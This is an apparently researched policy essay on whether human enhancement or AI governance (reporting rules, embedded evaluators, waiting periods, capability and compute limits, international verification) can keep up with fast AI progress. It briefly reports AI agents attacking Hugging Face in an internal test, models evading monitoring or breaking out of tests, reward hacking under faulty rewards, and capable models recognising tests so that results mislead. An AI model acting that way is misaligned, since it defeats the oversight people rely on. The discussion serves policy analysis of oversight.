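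Commenters on *SRG 4* disagreed about whether such a partnership still counts as human enhancement. One argued that a team of people and steadily improving AI has no upper limit to its intelligence and could keep AI development under control. Another replied that the AI would then supply most of the intelligence. A defender of the partnership accepted this but thought people would still supply the initiative and creativity. People may be supplying less of both, since some OpenAI researchers now develop their ideas with Codex.

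Advocates of merging with AI want a much closer connection. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects microscopic robots in the bloodstream to link people's brains to computers during the 2030s, which would make AI an extension of human thought. Musk has similar hopes for later versions of Neuralink's implant. But the machine part of a merged mind could keep growing while the biological part stayed the same size. If the machine did 99% of the thinking, the person would still face the original oversight problem of telling whether it was serving their aims.

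### How the delays compare with AI progress

| Route | Largest effect shown in people | When an enhanced supervisor might start work |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | None measured; about 7 IQ points predicted from ten embryos | Late 2040s |
| Iterated embryo selection | None | 2050s or later |
| Gene editing | None on intelligence | Late 2040s or later |
| Brain implants | Paralysed people match an ordinary mouse user | Unknown |
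| Whole brain emulation | None | Unknown |
| AI tools | Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled, mostly because of AI | Now |

In a fast takeoff, genetic enhancement would come far too late. On Chan and colleagues' timetable, AI progress would reach ten times its present speed in 17 months. A child from an embryo implanted at the start would then be about eight months old. Supervisors would have AI tools and whatever implants already worked.

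Steady AI progress would also far outpace a child's development. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold, from 27 hours to roughly 14 years of full-time work. The trend may slow before then, but selected or edited children could become useful supervisors only if AI barely advanced for more than two decades.

Biological enhancement therefore matters for oversight only during a long plateau or an enforced halt. A plateau caused by a shortage of chips or data could end before the enhanced children grew up, and a halt would have to last through several changes of government.

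Whether enhancement could close the capability gap depends on the height of the ceiling. If AI stopped near human ability, even a small average gain would produce many more people able to follow its work. In a group of 100,000 people with an average IQ of 100, about 135 score above 145. If the average rises to 107 and the spread stays the same, about 565 do. This assumes that the predicted gain holds for the most able people, which nobody has tested.

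Ordinary embryo selection could not raise people to an AI ceiling far above human ability. Greenblatt's guess about a millionfold increase in effective compute suggests that the gap between such an AI and the best human expert would be three times that expert's lead over a typical one. If that lead were worth 30 IQ points, a supervisor would need 90 points more than the best expert to match the AI. Eight rounds of iterated embryo selection would add 92 points on the idealised figures. This is only a rough illustration because IQ is a poor measure of such differences, and it leaves out AI's advantages in speed and numbers.

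A takeoff that ended at a ceiling would also leave plenty of time for enhancement afterwards. But unenhanced people would have had to keep control during the takeoff.

### Whether smarter supervisors would be worth having

MIRI's researchers do not think enhanced people could keep pace with unrestrained AI. The *If Anyone Builds It* site compares enhanced people to horses turned into cyborgs with 1908 technology, which would not have competed with the Model T. An enhanced person might learn to control ten computers by thought, but an AI could control a million and work thousands of times as fast. The site still supports research on enhancement, though not as a substitute for halting AI development, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger.

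Bostrom agrees that enhancement would not let people keep up, since machines can ultimately process far more information than any brain. He thinks enhancement would bring superintelligent machines sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still considers it beneficial on balance, because more competent people would then oversee the transition. He urges talented mathematicians not to wait for enhancement before working on the control problem, his term for the task of making superintelligent systems safe.

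On this view, enhanced people might only have to discover how to build a safe AI system or check its work, without matching its abilities. A good method could remain useful even if the system were far more capable than they were. The drawback Bostrom identifies depends on what other work they do. If AI development were continuing, many would probably join the companies making AI more capable, because those companies pay well. During an enforced halt they could not lawfully do that work, so more of the benefit of enhancement would go to safety.

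### Whether AI could speed up enhancement

The delays would matter less if AI shortened them. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI below human level might help create far more intelligent people before anyone builds AI with general human ability. It acknowledges that this depends partly on how slowly and smoothly AI improves. Origin Genomics is testing gene editors that AI helped to design, which is an early sign of such help.

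AI can speed up research on genetic enhancement, but it can't make children grow up faster. Suppose a method needs ten years of research and the children then take twenty years to grow up. Doing the research ten times as fast shortens the total from 30 years to 21, and no amount of AI can bring it below 20. Chan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with vaccines. AI could accelerate their design, but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and administer them. AI research has fewer such steps, so a general improvement in AI would probably speed it up more than it would speed up human enhancement.

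Implants and emulation do not require waiting for a child to grow up, so AI could bring them forward by much more. Emulation, for example, involves tracing neurons through a huge number of microscope images, which is well suited to automation. But these are also the routes most likely to help AI developers first. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a partial account of how the brain stores thoughts might inspire AI researchers before biologists could turn it into an enhancement. Bostrom similarly expected work on emulation to lead to AI that borrows some of the brain's methods.

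AI far beyond human ability might design an enhancement treatment for adults that people would never have found. Supervisors who took it would be letting the systems they oversee redesign their brains, and they would need to check the design before they had the abilities it was meant to give them.

### Safety, consent and inequality

Embryo selection adds no new mutations, but variants that raise one trait may affect others in ways nobody has studied. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast cancer scores, advises against using such screening on its own, partly because its long-term effects on children's health are unknown. Gene editing can accidentally change other parts of the DNA, and children would pass those changes on to their descendants. Implants require brain surgery, and the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient partly pulled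 out of the brain. The company says it has since fixed the problem and has recorded no serious harm from the device.

Parents who want to select an embryo have little protection against exaggerated claims. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate the underlying science must be, and companies rarely face consequences for misleading advertising.

An adult can agree to an implant, but an embryo cannot agree to selection or editing, and neither can later generations. Children enhanced to supervise AI may also not want the job when they grow up, and pressuring them to take it would be hard to defend.

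Critics also fear a new genetic inequality. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the cost of ordinary selection at $1,000 to $5,000, and gives a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for iterated selection. Polygenic scores predict less well for people without European ancestry, because researchers have built most of them from European data. If only a small enhanced group could understand advanced AI, everyone else would have to trust that group as well as the machines.

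Public opinion is mostly unfavourable. In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with attitudes to IVF, which improved greatly after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

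## Whether governance could keep up

Governance can start sooner than genetic enhancement, which requires waiting for children to grow up, but it is still slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree.

### How long rules take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. Developers' duties under those rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or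 €15 million, whichever is higher.

International rules can take even longer. According to The Science Diplomat, governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion at the UN. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

Suppose a legislature could pass an AI law and start enforcing it within two years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would double about 6.7 times in that time. They would rise roughly a hundredfold, from 27 hours to 2,700, which is over a year of full-time work. At the historical average of 210 days per doubling, they would rise about elevenfold.

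Time horizon measures the length of tidy tasks with checkable answers that a model completes half the time, so a hundredfold rise does not mean that AI would be a hundred times as intelligent or do research a hundred times as fast. The hundredfold figure also assumes that the trend continues for two more years. Even if it does, a duty to report any AI system that breaks out of a test would suit stronger systems just as well, though a rule that named a particular benchmark score might need rewriting before it took effect.

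A fast takeoff would leave legislators less time. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could reach ten times its present speed about a year and a half after AI took over all AI research. If legislators waited until AI had taken over that research to start work on a law, and the law took two years to come into force, it would take effect about six months after progress reached that speed.

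Voluntary agreements are quicker. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, about three months after the signing and less than one doubling time. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

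Unlike enhancement, governance can also change the pace of AI. If rules lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, time horizons would grow tenfold in two years instead of a hundredfold, so later rules would have less to catch up with. Milder rules that lengthened the doubling time only to four months would still allow 64-fold growth.

### Reporting and embedded evaluators

Governments can't respond to an acceleration they don't know about, and AI companies use their strongest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover this internal use poorly or do not specify what companies should measure. They propose that companies send standard reports to governments and outside auditors on how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly algorithms are improving and how people oversee the systems involved. Companies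 would also report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would allow better estimates of r.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law that would require risk assessments. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, instead of waiting until its release.

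A company that writes its own assessment can choose what to emphasise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy for its own use.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, can check such reports against internal records. Chan and colleagues compare them with inspectors at American nuclear plants and banks. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz praises both companies but says neither provides the full access that "employee-like" implies, because full access would put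 trade secrets at risk. Redactions caused the same problem in METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's pace.

An evaluator can warn people about a dangerous model without the power to stop it. Amodei therefore wants public agencies to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because researchers cannot yet reliably measure the risks.

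### Rules triggered by thresholds

Governments can apply strict rules only above a threshold, which spares most developers the cost of complying. Many existing laws base the threshold on training compute, which is easy to measure. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26.

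Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume AI advances mainly through larger pretraining runs, even though companies were turning to reasoning models. Better algorithms weaken compute thresholds further. A rule that applied only to individual models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

A rule could instead apply when AI speeds up research by a set amount, which is closer to what supervisors worry about but much harder to measure. Anthropic has such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing severe risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make, or expect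 to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its baseline pace. The second counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration looks likely.

Anthropic changed its position on the second test several times in 2026:

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2 |
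| 26 October | Anthropic's filing to sell shares | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | It has already missed one in this way, and may meet the threshold imminently |
| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | The company has met the threshold |

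METR examined the August claim in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that the figures in the private version of the risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November with her view that the threshold "has already been crossed", which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

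The available data could not have settled the matter, because METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3, includes values well below and well above the threshold. 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* reports Toby Ord's argument that the test scores alone support a figure of only about 1.4 if Mythos Preview's unusually large training run caused a one-off jump.

Anthropic avoided this problem in its answer on 10 November by saying it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner thinks there is good reason to count expectations, because scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over. But METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts, and Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders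 cannot check the decision.

It is also unclear what follows from meeting the threshold. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, have AI search the records for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and improve security. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to on its own. In its November filing, Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish had promised a report on the threshold and new safety steps within weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

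Recognising the threshold late may have done little harm this time, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In a fast takeoff, though, several generations of AI could appear during a four-month delay between crossing a threshold and announcing it.

### Waiting periods between models

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. In his November outline, he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a significantly more capable model for safety work but not to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

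A wait of this kind sets a minimum time between generations. By Engels and colleagues' arithmetic, fewer generations a year would make the risk of losing control build up more slowly. The benefit would be smaller if companies made a larger jump each time. They might also avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to trigger it.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such measures would gain. He generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

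| Measure | Median delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout a takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The gains are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. In effect, the AI doing the research is always two or three months out of date, and the whole acceleration happens a few months later. Lifland's figures are highly uncertain, and they come from the model that the AI Futures Project had to adjust heavily to fit METR's findings.

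Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is somewhat low. Other research continues during the delay, and the company can apply what it learns when training starts.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a company is waiting. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because it mentioned a delay in its October filing and a false statement there would carry legal risks. Evaluators inside the company could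 check the dates and the exemptions if Anthropic gave them the necessary records.

### Agreed limits on capability

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even an AI system with the right goals might escape human control if it became too much more capable than people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes their solution as a series of industry-wide capability limits, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves, so human enhancement would directly affect how far AI could go.

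OpenAI proposes to set the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text and rises and falls with the model's pretraining loss. The conditions for passing the first limit would concern whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this weakened its competitive position. With a shared limit, a company that slowed down could be more confident that its rivals were doing the same.

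OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The proposal also gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei would put the decision in law.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He welcomed OpenAI's openness about its data and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would also have restricted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3.

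Kaplan also expects companies to find ways around a limit on loss, partly by relying more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards in that training are faulty, the model can learn to score well without doing what people want. Anthropic's larger recent models have shown less misaligned behaviour in automated tests than its smaller ones, so limiting pretraining might even favour worse-behaved models. But more capable models are also better at recognising a test, so these results may be misleading.

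Losses are also hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that two equally capable models can have different losses because developers divide text into tokens differently and use different training data. The post also quotes a METR employee who still considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, because so much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

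Kaplan prefers a combination of general capability scores, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors and a delay before companies use a new model internally. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a model has passed. Companies would have to agree on how to weigh the results before a dispute arose.

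### Limits on computing power

Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than make each new model wait for proof that it is safe. An inspector could enforce such a cap by counting chips and checking their use, without judging whether a model was dangerous. The largest data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide.

A cap would fix the stock of chips, as the growth models assume, so its effect depends on how much compute limits AI research, which is still disputed. If AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a takeoff could continue despite the cap. Regulators could respond by lowering the cap every year, but companies would resist if that meant switching off equipment they had already paid for.

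Companies also use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. Inspectors would need to tell the two uses apart, perhaps from records of what the chips were running. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators in advance on ways to pause particular research workloads during an emergency. This would be less disruptive than closing a whole data centre, which might also be running services for hospitals or banks.

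The power to stop computation can be abused. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed mechanism that lets a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. Court review, published reasons and time limits could reduce this risk, but slow reviews would make the mechanism less useful in a fast takeoff.

### Verification between countries

A country that slows its own companies may worry that a rival will overtake them. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tight controls on chip exports to China and talks with the Chinese government about safety. In the September essay, he asked the United States to seek international coordination, and he has since praised White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help during an accident, but it can't show whether either side is secretly training a stronger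 model.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more demanding system. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of training runs, tracked AI chips and checked how they were used. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect.

Research is much harder to monitor than chips. A few people can work out a better algorithm without building anything outsiders could see, and each improvement in efficiency reduces the number of chips a secret project would need. MIRI's researchers think the agreement they proposed would have been technically sufficient at the time, but they acknowledge that advances in AI could make it less effective and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

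Delay therefore makes verification harder. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing compliance-checking tools now, before governments have agreed on any limits. Meanwhile, countries could share incident reports and agree on which warning signs to disclose. Those steps require less trust than inspections and would give officials from rival countries some practice in working together.

### What each position assumes about AI progress

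Chan and colleagues consider a takeoff possible but uncertain. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. They recommend monitoring, ways to slow AI research, emergency plans, war games, better medical defences against biological attacks and legal safeguards on governments' own use of AI.

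In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect faster change, with AI driving a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate the effect on decisions, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. AI advisers might help, but human thinking speed and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions.

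They think later AI systems could help with some problems, so people need not solve all of them beforehand. But they think people should start now on problems that will arrive before that help does, and on agreements that will become harder to reach later, such as how to share power once very advanced AI exists. Their argument does not require a software-driven takeoff, since they expect total AI research labour to keep growing far faster than the human workforce even without one. An early plateau in AI capabilities would undermine the argument.

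MIRI's researchers want an international halt because they think nobody knows how to control superintelligence and see no reason to expect AI to stop short of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes an international slowdown. Lifland, one of its authors, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try to negotiate an agreement and, if that failed, resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

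Lifland and Amodei both expect rapid progress but disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks the work needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a domestic waiting period can't provide enough time, even if companies fully observe it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

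In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor assume much slower change. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of useful applications, and they expect that spread to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity transformed factories only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means making society better at detecting, limiting and recovering from harm. They oppose trying to keep advanced AI in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power.

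Slow adoption gives most institutions more time, but AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Resilience would still help in a takeoff, since no set of rules will prevent every failure, but it might not be enough if the first serious failure were irreversible.

Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes Amodei's proposed law and called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules in their own favour. Sacks argued in an August 2025 social media post that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong because the leading models had similar abilities and none was pulling away by improving itself. Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposes any form of robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

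METR's findings since then have weakened Sacks's argument about self-improvement, though leading companies could still accelerate at about the same rate. The charge of regulatory capture does not depend on how fast AI improves. Diario TI notes that Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies, which spares small developers. But a newcomer would still have to meet the requirements once it reached the frontier, and established companies could afford them more easily.

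### Measures for every course of progress

Choosing some of these measures does not require settling whether AI progress will plateau or take off, because the measures differ in how their benefits and drawbacks depend on the course of progress.

| Measure | Plateau | Steady progress | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and embedded evaluators | Modest cost; helps confirm the plateau | Shows whether the pace is changing | Gives earlier warning |
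| Waiting periods for much stronger models | Rarely apply | Delay benefits by weeks or months | Gain a few months unless extended |
| Tools for verification | Cost of research and testing | Support limited agreements | Essential for an international slowdown |
| Strict compute caps or a halt | High enforcement cost, with little to prevent | Large loss of benefits if AI would have been safe | Strongest brake, if already in place |

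Reporting, embedded evaluators, research on verification, better security and emergency plans are worth having in all three scenarios. Existing AI systems could still cause accidents during a plateau. Governments would also need reliable figures to tell whether a plateau was real or a company was keeping its best models secret.

Waiting periods are a reasonable addition because they would cause little delay unless AI were advancing quickly. If no company produced a much more capable model for five years, a rule that applied only to such models would delay nothing. If progress were steady, the rule would postpone useful discoveries along with the dangers. Many people could die if a new medical treatment arrived four months late, so legislators should weigh those losses against the safety work the wait allows.

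Caps and halts are harder to justify in advance. If AI were about to plateau, a halt would prevent little progress, but governments would still have to pay for inspections, restrict some legitimate research and give officials powers they might misuse. An expensive halt that proved unnecessary might also make the public less willing to accept limits later. The case for a halt is strongest if a fast takeoff is likely and losing control would be irreversible, because waiting for clear evidence could then mean acting too late.

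Legislators could limit the harm from a wrong forecast by passing the legal powers now but allowing the strictest ones to be used only when several warning signs appear together. Anthropic's experience suggests that the test should not depend on one company's judgement of a single number. A law could let independent evaluators trigger a short pause, require an agency to review it within weeks, and end it automatically unless the agency renewed it. If AI capabilities plateaued, the powers would go unused and could expire after a few years.
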